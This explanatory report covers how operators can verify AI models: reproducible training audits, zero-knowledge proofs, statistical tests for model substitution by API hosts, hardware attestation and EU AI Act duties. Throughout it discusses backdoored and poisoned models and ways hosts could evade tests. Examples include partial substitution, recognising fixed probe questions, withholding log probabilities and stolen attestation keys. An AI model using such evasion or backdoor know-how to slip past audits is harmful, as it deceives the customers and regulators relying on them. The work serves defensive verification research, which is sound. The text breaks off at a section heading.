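Gensyn designed Open-1B's training to give the same result on any supported machine, including Apple laptops. Its software adds numbers in the same order on every machine and never merges a multiplication with an addition. It calculates each random number from the seed and a position, so the number of processors doesn't affect it. The document order depends only on the seed and the dataset. Gensyn published the data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every hundredth step. Anyone can load a checkpoint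 and repeat the work of all 48 processors, one after another, on a single machine.

Repeating the whole run on one processor of the kind Gensyn used would take about 3.7 years, by a rough calculation. Donaghy and colleagues therefore propose that many volunteers each check a part. The run divides into about 810 stretches of 100 steps between checkpoints, and each stretch would take one such processor about 37 hours. Volunteers who checked every stretch would expose even a single false step, which random checks would almost always miss. A volunteer could falsely report a match, so each stretch needs at least one honest checker. A reported mismatch is easier to trust because anybody can repeat the check.

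As a result, Gensyn's software trained the model about five times more slowly than a well-optimised standard program on the same 48 processors. Volunteers also rely on a Gensyn library, which the company calls proprietary, to do the arithmetic. As with Thompson's compiler, the same fault in every copy would not show up as a mismatch.

### Proofs that keep the data secret

The methods described so far require the verifier to see the data. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by convincing the verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement might be that running a particular program on a dataset with one hash produces weights with another hash.

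In simplified form, the developer writes the whole calculation as equations and encodes all the intermediate numbers in a polynomial. It commits to the polynomial, and the verifier checks it at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree n can agree at no more than n points. If n is a billion and the verifier picks from about 2²⁵⁵ possible points, a false polynomial passes with a probability of at most

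10⁹ ÷ 2²⁵⁵ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁶⁸.

One false step anywhere changes the polynomial almost everywhere, so checking the polynomial at a single point is enough. Spot-checking the steps themselves would miss a false step if the verifier happened to check other steps.

Producing a proof of training takes the developer an enormous amount of work, although the verifier can check it with little. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system called Kaizen that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier. Srivastava and colleagues give a figure of 22 minutes for a batch of 16 images. At 15 minutes a step, a proof for Open-1B's training run would take 2.3 years. The actual time would be far longer, because each of Open-1B's steps involves much more arithmetic.

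Fine-tuning is a more realistic target. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for a company that trains an adapter on private data. The company commits to the data, the starting model and the settings. It then proves that each training step used examples from the committed data and updated the adapter correctly, and combines these proofs into one. The system can also enforce quotas, such as a limit on medical examples, without revealing which examples the company used.

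Akgül and colleagues report that each training step took 17 to 31 seconds to prove, depending on the size of the adapter. The final proof was about 4 megabytes, and a laptop checked it in under a fifth of a second. One pass through their main dataset of 200,000 examples, in batches of 64, is 3,125 steps, which would take about 15 hours to prove at the faster rate. The proofs use approximate arithmetic, which made the model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, 2% to 3% worse.

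These figures need confirmation on a named model, because Akgül and colleagues give neither the base model nor its size. An adapter is small, but every training step sends the text through the whole base model. Liang and colleagues took 41 to 59 seconds to prove the main operations of a single pass, without training, on 512-token passages through models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Akgül and colleagues report proving a full training step on 2,048-token passages in less time. Better hardware or a much smaller model might explain the difference.

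Liang and colleagues prove how well a model performs, not how it was trained, despite their paper's title. The developer commits to its weights, an auditor then chooses the test passages, and the developer proves its model's score on them. The developer can't tune the model to the test or substitute a better one, and the weights remain secret. The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on how long the training took, so the method could handle larger models. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. But the proof doesn't show anything about the training data, and a backdoored model would get a good score unless the auditor's passages happened to contain the trigger.

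| Method | What the verifier checks | Largest model tested | Cost | Who sees the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | The largest updates | ResNet-50 | Storing checkpoints; re-running some steps | Verifier |
| Choi and colleagues | Signs of memorisation; suspicious segments | 1 billion parameters | About 1.3% of training, plus re-runs | Verifier |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Every step, exactly | 117 million | Repeating the training | Auditor |
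| Donaghy and colleagues | Any step, exactly | 1.6 billion | Training about five times slower | Everyone |
| Akgül and colleagues | Every step of training an adapter | Not stated | 17–31 seconds per step; 4 MB proof | Nobody else |
| Liang and colleagues | A test score, not the training | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the main operations | Nobody else |

### Valid proofs for harmful models

Even a perfect proof would show only that the developer used the data it committed to. Like an accurate training record, it can be valid even if the dataset is poisoned. Open-1B's dataset contains about 332 million documents from four public collections. Gensyn relied on the filters the collections' makers had applied and added only a few simple ones. An audit of the training would not expose someone who had planted text in one of the collections.

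An auditor can be certain which documents a model saw, but working out their effect on it is a separate and much harder problem. In subliminal learning, for example, the documents may be nothing but lists of numbers. Donaghy and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that an audit lets people be certain which biases may be present in a model.

The training program can be harmful too. A developer could commit to code with an extra penalty that trains a secret loyalty into the model, then prove that it ran the code faithfully. Somebody therefore has to read the code, which is much shorter than the data. A developer could also hide a backdoor in the random numbers used for training, as Goldwasser and colleagues did with their undetectable backdoor. Choi and colleagues' rule that developers must derive their random numbers from the data would block that trick, because a developer could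 try different seeds but couldn't choose the numbers directly.

A proof also covers only one stage of a model's history. Jia and colleagues require a separate proof for the starting weights whenever training begins from an existing model. The bank would need proofs for its 4-bit assistant's pretraining, fine-tuning and any reinforcement learning, and then an exact recomputation of the conversion to 4 bits. Open-1B's audit covers only pretraining.

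Proofs of training are most useful to someone who also examines the data. Lamerton and Roger's monitor found a loyalty by reading the training conversations, after questioning the model had failed to reveal it. Such a search is pointless if the developer hands over a cleaned-up copy of the data. A proof of training would show whether the model was trained on the copy provided. It would also make training records more reliable for tracing which models were trained on a poisoned dataset.

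### Publishing everything

A developer can avoid the problem of secrecy by publishing its data and training recipe along with the weights. Donaghy and colleagues list OLMo, Apertus, Marin and Pythia as examples. Anyone can search the data without permission. If researchers discover that an attacker planted text on a certain website, anyone can check whether the data includes those pages. The bank could look up what the data contains about its own products and competitors. Openness also helps research on verification. Choi and colleagues could test their memorisation score on Pythia because its makers had published the exact order of the training data.

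Outsiders still can't confirm that the published data is complete, because the usual small differences between training runs could hide a few hundred undeclared documents. Open-1B was an attempt to remove that doubt. Its training run used 48 processors for 29.5 days, or about 34,000 processor-hours. The model averaged 25.4 on a set of standard tests, against 31.9 for the similarly sized OLMo 2 1B, which had trained on ten times as much text. If Open-1B's roughly fivefold slowdown applied to a leading developer whose ordinary training run cost $100 million (an invented figure), a run that anyone could check would cost about $500 million.

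Leading developers have other reasons to keep their data private. They treat their data and methods as trade secrets, which competitors could copy if they were published. Liang and colleagues note that models can memorise and leak sensitive examples, which makes institutions reluctant to let outsiders examine either the data or the weights. Publication could also give copyright holders evidence for a lawsuit. It could weaken security too, because an outsider who knew exactly how a developer filters its data could write poison to get past the filters, as an insider can now. That risk is smaller for data the developer has already used, and it has to be weighed against the benefit of letting many more researchers look for poison.

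The developer could instead show the data to an auditor but not to the public. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer give the verifier only hashes, and supply the data and weights inside an isolated computing cluster that both sides trust. If the cluster had the same hardware as the developer's, the auditor might not need Gensyn's slow arithmetic. DeepSeek has built training software whose runs repeat exactly on its own machines, so an auditor with matching machines could re-run chosen segments and check that the hashes match exactly. The bank would have to trust the auditor, but it would no longer have to take the developer's word for which data the developer used in the segments the auditor checked.

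## Proving which model answers a request

A customer who reaches a model over a network receives only its answers, so even perfect evidence about a set of weights doesn't show that those weights produced the answers. The hypothetical bank can check its 4-bit file before handing it to its cloud host, but it can't see what the host's machines load afterward. The bank's own customers have to trust both the bank and the host.

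### What can change without notice

Large models are expensive to run, so a host can save money by answering with a smaller model or a lower-precision copy while charging for the original. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a host may also do this for less cynical reasons, such as sending requests to a less busy model at peak times.

A host can also leave the weights alone and alter the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation and that customers usually can't see. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that modified system prompts reached users of Grok on the social network X in three incidents in 2025. The company blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

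The strongest evidence of substitution concerns unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where the answers come from. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers. The study tested three of the services in depth, across 24 endpoints (network addresses that each offer a particular model). Eleven endpoints failed an identity test based on their answers to specially written questions. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. This kind of identity test can't prove which model a reseller ran, and results from three popular resellers are weak evidence about established cloud companies. Still, some of the 187 papers may report results for a model the researchers never used.

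### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

Asking a model what it is doesn't work well. Cai and colleagues found that models could often name their family or developer, but gave reliable answers about their size or precision less than 5% of the time. A host can also write a false identity into the system prompt. Comparing answers word for word fails too, because differences in hardware and software can change the output. Even with random choice switched off, answers from the researchers' own copies of two models never exactly matched the hosts' answers.

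Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compared whole collections of answers. The customer sends the same prompts many times to the host and to a trusted copy of the model. For any two answers to the same prompt, let k be the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test then computes

D = (average k within the trusted answers) + (average k within the host's answers) − 2 × (average k between the two).

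If one model wrote everything, answers from different collections should be as alike as answers from the same collection, and D should be near zero. If answers agree in 12 positions on average within each collection but only 9 between them, D is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. To judge whether chance could explain a 6, the customer can shuffle the answers between the collections many times and count how often D comes out at least that high.

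With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected quantized and watermarked copies at a median rate of 77.4%. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues ran it on 31 endpoints from nine companies offering Meta's Llama models, for less than a dollar per audit. It flagged 11 endpoints, some of which differed from Meta's weights as much as a different model would. The test can't tell a cheaper copy from a faulty setting, so the flagged endpoints aren't necessarily fraudulent. Liang is also a co-founder of Together AI, one of the nine companies, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no company saw the results before publication.

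### When only some answers come from a substitute

A host can make detection harder by using a substitute model for only some requests. Cai and colleagues found that Gao and colleagues' test did no better than chance when an 8-bit copy supplied a fifth of the answers.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, look for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write. The auditor needs the model's weights, and runs each answer through them one token at a time. The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. For the whole answer, the score is

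z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) ÷ √(Σσₜ²),

where sₜ is the surprise of token t, Hₜ is the average surprise the model itself would expect at that point, and σₜ² is the variance. If an answer has a total surprise of 54 where the model would expect 30 with a variance of 36, then z is 24 ÷ 6 = 4. The model's own answers rarely score above 3.

Honest hosts complicate this because they choose different temperature settings, which control how often a model picks unlikely tokens. A higher temperature raises the score of every answer, so the method first finds the temperature at which the scores balance out around zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. It flags the host if this count exceeds a limit of five to eight out of 200, depending on the model and the type of request.

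The method's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 endpoints that appeared to be honest. When a substitute supplied 10% of the answers, the method caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in fees. Adapted versions of Gao and colleagues' test and the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) caught essentially none of the 10% substitutions they faced once they had to tolerate the same range of honest settings.

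Audits can still miss a substitute that is closely related to the expected model. One deployment of the previous release of a Qwen model was detected at most 7% of the time in audits with long answers, even when it supplied a quarter of them. Endpoints that ran 4-bit weights nearly always passed when the answers were short. Yet a host that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, would have failed about 27% of short-answer audits of its own service if Mei and colleagues hadn't allowed for a common setting that discourages repetition.

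### Testing models whose weights are secret

Nobody outside the developer can run a closed model's weights, but a customer can compare a reseller's service with the developer's own. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, do this by asking models to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, and those options differ from model to model.

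Suppose the developer's service, asked 1,000 times for a colour, picks blue 700 times, green 200 and red 100. A reseller, asked 50 times, picks blue 20 times, green 20 and red 10. Pooling the two gives the counts to expect if both run the same model, and the test adds up

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² ÷ expected

over all six counts. Here χ² is about 19.9. Two identical models would differ this much only about once in 20,000 tries.

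The full audit uses five such questions, each asked 50 times, and combines the results so that one strong discrepancy counts even if the other four questions reveal none. Miao and colleagues tested it on all 240 pairings of 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. For the four advertised models they studied most closely, the audit was correct more than 99.5% of the time and cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents per run.

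Those figures are for a reseller that replaces the model completely and doesn't know about the test. Five fixed questions are easy to recognise, and a reseller could send just those to the real model. Mei and colleagues' method is harder to dodge this way because it works with ordinary prompts.

An audit can also mistake a changed setting for a substituted model. With a budget of 80, the audit in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged 78% of substitutions and only 8% of small temperature changes, but it also flagged 61% of cases in which the same model was running with a different reasoning effort setting. A customer whose audit flags a model should ask the host for an explanation before accusing it of substitution.

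### Watching for silent updates

A customer can notice that a model has changed without knowing what it was before. Some services return log probabilities with each answer, which show how likely the model considered its leading candidates for each token. Chauvin and colleagues send a service the single letter "x", ask for one token back, and repeat this every hour. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i before and after a suspected change, the test statistic is the average of |aᵢ − bᵢ| over all n tokens:

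S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|.

On models with up to 8 billion parameters, this check could reveal a single step of fine-tuning. Running it hourly would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints at ten companies for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes at seven of them. Thirty-four of the changes affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same. When the researchers asked some of the companies about earlier changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

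The method doesn't show whether the host changed the weights or only its chips or software. It was least sensitive to training with adapters, which an attacker can use to plant a backdoor. Still, it could detect a backdoored replacement that tests of behaviour miss, because the training that planted the backdoor can shift the log probabilities of the letter "x" even if the model answers every ordinary prompt normally.

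A host can stop this monitoring by withholding log probabilities. Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to many companies' models, returned them. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, so one-token requests no longer worked. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this to avoid scrutiny.

| Test | What the customer needs | Requests | Result | How a host can get past it |
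|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | A trusted copy | About 250 | Median detection of 77% for quantized or watermarked copies | Use the substitute for some requests only |
| Mei and colleagues | The advertised model's weights | 200 | At least 69% detection of 10% substitution in 13 of 16 settings | Use a close relative |
| Miao and colleagues | The developer's own service | 250 | Over 99.5% correct on full replacement, for four models | Recognise the five questions |
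| Chauvin and colleagues | Log probabilities | One per hour | 37 suspected changes at 189 endpoints | Withhold log probabilities |

### How hardware attestation works

A host that wants to cooperate can offer much better evidence. Many server processors can set up a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose memory the hardware encrypts. The machine's owner and operating system are not supposed to be able to read or alter anything inside it. Hardware attestation is a statement, signed by the processor, about what this area contains. If the bank's host offered it, the process would go roughly like this:

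1. The host publishes the program that runs the model, along with the program's expected measurement, which is a hash.
2. The processor starts the protected area and measures the code it loads there.
3. That program loads the weights and computes their hash.
4. The program creates a new pair of keys. The processor signs a statement containing the code measurement, the hash of the weights and the new public key.
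5. The bank's software checks the signature and compares both hashes with the published values. If everything matches, it encrypts its requests with the public key, so that only the protected area can read them.

The processor signs with a secret key that is not supposed to leave the chip, and the manufacturer issues a certificate for that key. This is how the bank can tell a real processor from a program pretending to be one. In a common design, the processor builds up the measurement from the components c₁, c₂ and so on as it loads them:

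m₁ = H(m₀ ‖ H(c₁)), m₂ = H(m₁ ‖ H(c₂)), …

Changing any component, or the order in which they load, changes the final value.

The processor measures the program, which in turn measures the weights, so somebody has to read the program's source code to make sure that it reports the right hash and can't swap the weights afterwards. A reproducible build then lets others confirm that this source code produces the published measurement.

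If the program accepts a system prompt from the host while running, the host can change the prompt without affecting any hash in the signed statement. The bank should also ask for a program that either includes the system prompt in that statement or doesn't allow one.

Large models run mainly on graphics processors, so the protection has to cover them too. On NVIDIA's recent chips, the graphics processor produces its own signed report, and the hardware encrypts the traffic between chips (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*).

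Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, already uses this principle. Apple publishes the measurements of its server software in a public log, and the phone sends a request only to a server whose measurement appears there. The customer still relies on Apple as the model's developer, but Apple can't secretly run different software for one person.

### What it costs

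Confidential computing, the industry's name for working inside such protected areas, slows a model down by an amount that depends heavily on the software. On NVIDIA's B200 chips, Asad and Grunseid measured a speed loss of about 1% to 3% in well-configured systems and 30% to 40% with standard settings. The arithmetic runs at nearly full speed, but the encrypted channel that carries work from the main processor to the graphics processor causes a delay. Each submission took about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5. A test program that made 181 submissions for every step of text generation ran 2.4 times slower, but bundling each step's submissions into one cut the slowdown to 4%.

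The two researchers work for Confidential.ai, so independent measurements are useful. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested two models on an older chip at Anonym, a part of Mozilla. In protected mode, the models produced 15% and 17.5% fewer tokens per second, and users waited 22% and 28% longer for the first token. On the same type of chip, Cai and colleagues measured a throughput loss of less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and 15% with one. Wang and colleagues recommend planning for 15% to 25% extra capacity, which seems a sensible starting point for a host that hasn't tuned its software.

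Hashing the weights adds a delay when the model loads, not with every request. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, estimate that an ordinary processor can take several minutes to hash a 100-gigabyte model. Like Gan and Ghodsi, they propose hashing on the graphics processor. They also combine the hashes of separate pieces in a tree, so that a small update requires rehashing only the pieces that changed. The model must still be transferred to the graphics processor, which takes about half a minute for a one-terabyte model at the 32 gigabytes per second they cite for the connection. The version of their design in which the hardware certifies the result also depends on Intel features that were not yet available.

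A zero-knowledge proof could show which weights produced an answer without special hardware. But Chauvin and colleagues note that one such system takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is far too slow for a chatbot.

### Tying a test result to the model in use

Safety tests are of limited use to a customer who can't tell whether the tested model is the one that answers. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses hardware attestation to link the tested model to the one that answers. The developer sends its encrypted weights into a protected area, and an auditor sends in encrypted test questions and the code that marks the answers. Neither sees the other's material, so the developer can't train its model on the questions and the auditor can't copy the weights. The only output is a signed statement containing the score and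 the hashes of the weights and the test. The statement goes into a public log.

When the model later goes into service, another protected area loads the weights and stops if their hash differs from the audited one. Each answer comes with a statement linking the weights, the prompt, the answer and the audit score. If the audited model gave a customer dangerous advice, the customer could prove it to a regulator. The system would also detect when a host deployed the wrong version by mistake.

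As an optional first step, the protected area can quantize the model itself and sign a statement, listing both files' hashes, that the quantized file came from the original. The bank could then rely on the processor instead of recomputing the conversion.

Schnabl and colleagues also suggest auditing a quantized copy as an approximation of the full model that the developer serves. This is risky because a model can behave well at one precision and badly at another, as the models built by Egashira and colleagues do. The bank should insist that the audited model and the served model have the same hash.

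Their prototype ran a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's servers, without a graphics processor. It generated fewer than two tokens per second, compared with 202 for an ordinary graphics processor running the full-precision model, and cost about 48 times as much per token. Most of that gap comes from the lack of a graphics processor. Judging by the later measurements on NVIDIA chips, the protection itself would add far less overhead.

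### Attacks on the hardware

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. The attacker places a device between a server's processor and its memory and records the data passing between them, according to SecurityWeek. The memory is encrypted, but SC Media reports that Intel's and AMD's chips use deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. The researchers used these repetitions to recover secret keys. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment cost less than $1,000 and that the stolen keys included attestation keys from fully updated machines.

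A host with such a key could run any model on an unprotected machine and sign a statement containing exactly the hashes the bank expects. The attack also undermines NVIDIA's protection, because a stolen key lets an attacker run AI workloads without that protection. Neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix. Schnabl and colleagues had assumed that encrypted memory would stop physical attacks, which is no longer true for these chips.

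The attack requires physical access to the server, so attestation remains good evidence against remote intruders. It is much weaker against the host, which owns the machines and is the party the bank wants to check. A large cloud company would risk a lot by tampering with its own servers to save on computing costs, but a small reseller with its own rack might be more tempted. Attestation works better for customers checking the bank, provided the statement reaches them directly, because the bank has no physical access to the host's hardware.

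Customers also have to trust the manufacturer, which could certify a false key or make a faulty chip. In Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, Amazon supplied both the protected hardware and the cloud service, so a customer worried about Amazon would gain little. They suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' hardware and letting each customer choose which result to believe. But a flaw in any one of those systems could leak the weights or the test questions.

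A backdoored model passes even flawless hardware attestation as easily as a clean one, just as it would pass a signature check. The bank should still keep the signed statements, because if researchers later find a backdoor in weights with a recorded hash, the bank can identify which of its past answers those weights produced.

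## What laws and government guidance require from developers and operators

Unless the law requires it, a cloud host can decline to offer hardware attestation, and a developer can decline to describe its training data. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to describe those models to the authorities, to companies that build on them and to the public.

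The Act calls a model's developer a provider. It calls a company that builds a product on a model a downstream provider, and an organisation that uses an AI system in its work a deployer. The hypothetical bank is probably both a downstream provider and a deployer, because it puts its own name on the assistant and its staff use it.

### What developers have to disclose

Article 53 requires the developer to write technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Annex XI of the Act lists the minimum contents, including the model's architecture, the main design choices, the training methods and the computing power used. The developer also has to describe the type and origin of its data, how it selected and cleaned the data, and how it looked for unsuitable sources. The documentation would answer many of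 the bank's questions, but the bank has no right to see it.

Under Annex XII, the bank is entitled to a shorter set of information, covering the model's intended tasks, size, licence, input and output formats, and the type and origin of its training data. The information must enable the bank to understand what the model can and can't do, although the developer may protect its trade secrets. Annex XII doesn't require the developer to disclose its design choices or its search for unsuitable data sources.

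The public gets a summary of the training content. In the Commission's template, published in July 2025, developers list the main datasets, the largest web domains they collected from, and the models that generated any synthetic data. If researchers discovered that someone had poisoned a large website, the summary could show which models were at risk. It wouldn't reveal 250 poisoned documents scattered across small sites, and Souly and colleagues found that 250 were enough to create a backdoor.

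None of these documents has to include a hash of the weights, so even if the developer describes its model accurately, the bank can't tell from the paperwork whether the file it has is the model described. The G7's bill of materials does include a hash, but it is voluntary.

Developers of the largest models have further duties under Article 55. They must evaluate their models, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour. They must also reduce any risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against attack. This protection could stop an intruder from planting a backdoor, which documentation cannot do.

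The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common estimate of the total is

6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, a little below the 10²⁵ threshold. Training the same model on 24 trillion tokens would put it just above.

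The information developers have to supply is mostly their own account of what they did. It still deserves more weight than a voluntary model card, because a developer can be fined for lying. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that runs a guide to the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million. However, a developer can't disclose a backdoor it doesn't know about.

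### Exemptions for open-weight models and small changes

The bank may not even get the Annex XII information. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to document it for the AI Office or downstream providers, unless the model is in the Article 55 group. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there for such a model, so the Commission may have nobody in the EU to question.

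The exemption makes some sense because anyone can examine open weights. But as earlier sections showed, the weights reveal little about the training data. The bank can't interpret them, so they don't make up for the useful documents it loses under the exemption.

A model with published weights can still fail to qualify for the exemption because of its licence. The Commission said in guidelines from July 2025 that a licence doesn't qualify if it forbids commercial use or sets special terms for companies with many users. The two House committee chairs whose report appears below say that some new licences for Chinese models require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Models with such licences would probably lose the exemption.

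Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before 2 August 2025 comply with the EU AI Act, and many operators still run such models.

The same guidelines say when someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties. The test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. For the 70-billion-parameter model above, a third is about 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations. Suppose a company fine-tunes it for the bank on 20,000 letters of 500 tokens each, going through them twice. By the same formula, that takes

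6 × 70 billion × 20 million ≈ 8.4 × 10¹⁸ operations,

or about one 250,000th of the threshold. A company that did cross the threshold would have to document only its own changes.

A computing threshold is a reasonable way to decide who has made a substantially new model, but it is poor at identifying who could have tampered with one, because tampering can take very little computing. In the experiments by Pallakonda and colleagues, some backdoors took hold with as few as 750 poisoned examples. Converting a model to 4 bits needs no training, so the bank's anonymous converter is even further below the threshold than the fine-tuner. Either could change the file completely without having to give the bank any information under Article 53.

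### What operators have to do

The Act's main duties for operators apply to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives the example of credit scoring that could deny someone a loan. An assistant that only drafts replies to customers wouldn't normally count as high-risk, but it would if the bank used it to judge applicants' creditworthiness. The classification is less clear for a loan-file summary that in practice settles the decision, and the bank should get legal advice before relying on one.

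If the bank did build a high-risk system, Article 25 would require a written agreement with its component suppliers, specifying the information, technical access and other help the bank needs to comply with the Act. This could be very useful, since the agreement could give the bank a right to the conversion settings or a sample of the fine-tuning data. Article 25 exempts most free and open-source components from this requirement, but not general-purpose models. It's hard to see how the bank would get such an agreement from a stranger whose model it had downloaded.

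Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and the poisoning of pre-trained components. Under Article 26, the bank, as a deployer, must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its performance and suspend it if it appears dangerous. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If those logs contain the inputs, they might later help the bank filter out an attacker's trigger, as Kaneko's results suggest.

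These requirements do not yet apply to high-risk systems. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that a package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

| What the Act requires | Who gets it | Evidence or statement? |
|---|---|---|
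| Technical documentation (Article 53, Annex XI) | AI Office, on request | Statement, though the AI Office can investigate it |
| Information for downstream providers (Article 53, Annex XII) | Companies such as the bank | Statement; with the weights, the bank can check a few items, such as the model's size |
| Copyright policy (Article 53) | AI Office, on request | Statement |
| Summary of training content (Article 53) | The public | Statement |
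| Evaluations (Article 55) | AI Office | Evidence about the behaviour tested, if others can repeat the tests |
| Incident reports (Article 55) | AI Office and national authorities | Evidence of a failure, in the developer's own words |
| Cybersecurity (Article 55) | Nobody automatically | A safeguard; any description of it is a statement until someone inspects it |
| Supplier agreement (Article 25) | Maker of a high-risk system | A promise, which can include access to evidence |
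| Operator's logs (Article 26) | Operator; authorities, on request | Evidence of what the system did |

Since 2 August 2026, a business that provides a chatbot has had to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The bank's customers would learn that the assistant is a machine, but the bank doesn't have to tell them which model it runs.

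### Checking what developers say

Model developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model itself (Article 92), require a developer to fix problems or withdraw the model (Article 93), and impose fines (Article 101). Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that these powers apply wherever the developer has its headquarters.

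Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of the largest models got extra questions about Article 55. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) puts the number of recipients at more than thirty. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the questions concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The answers will still be the developers' own statements, but a developer can be fined for a false one.

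Article 92 grants the strongest of these powers for an operator's purposes because it lets the Commission gather its own evidence. The Commission can evaluate a model when the developer's information is insufficient or when it needs to investigate large-scale risks from the biggest models. It can appoint outside experts and request access to the model through an interface or other means, including source code.

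Lamerton and Roger's audits suggest that questioning a model through an interface could easily miss a narrow loyalty, while reading the training conversations might expose it. An evaluator with a specific suspicion should therefore also ask for the training data. Article 91 seems broad enough to allow this, since it covers any information the Commission needs to assess compliance.

The AI Office may not have enough people to do this often. Its evaluation unit has about one person for each developer that received a request, based on the size given in Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office also prefers to start with informal discussions about compliance and use its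 formal powers if those fail, according to Wilson Sonsini.

Under Article 89(2), a downstream provider that suspects a developer of breaking Articles 53 to 55 can complain to the European Commission, whose *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains how. If the bank received a description of the training data that didn't match its own findings, it could submit those findings through this channel.

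The bank's customers have no such route. The European Commission tells people not to use its *AI Act complaints tool* for breaches of Articles 53 to 55, although the Future of Life Institute had suggested that the Act might let members of the public complain about models through national authorities. The tool covers only AI systems that the AI Office supervises itself, and the bank's assistant isn't one of them. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the Office mainly supervises systems built by the developer of the underlying model or by a company in the same group.

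A customer's complaint to a national authority could still have an effect. If an authority can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model, the AI Office has to provide that information. The regulator could then see material that the bank never received. But many national authorities weren't ready for this role. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that only eight of the EU's 27 member states had named a contact point by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

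Two other channels could provide evidence that an operator cannot obtain. A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, and the Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* also describes a secure tool for whistleblowers. An engineer who saw a colleague swap a model after testing might be the only person able to report it.

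### Advice from eight governments

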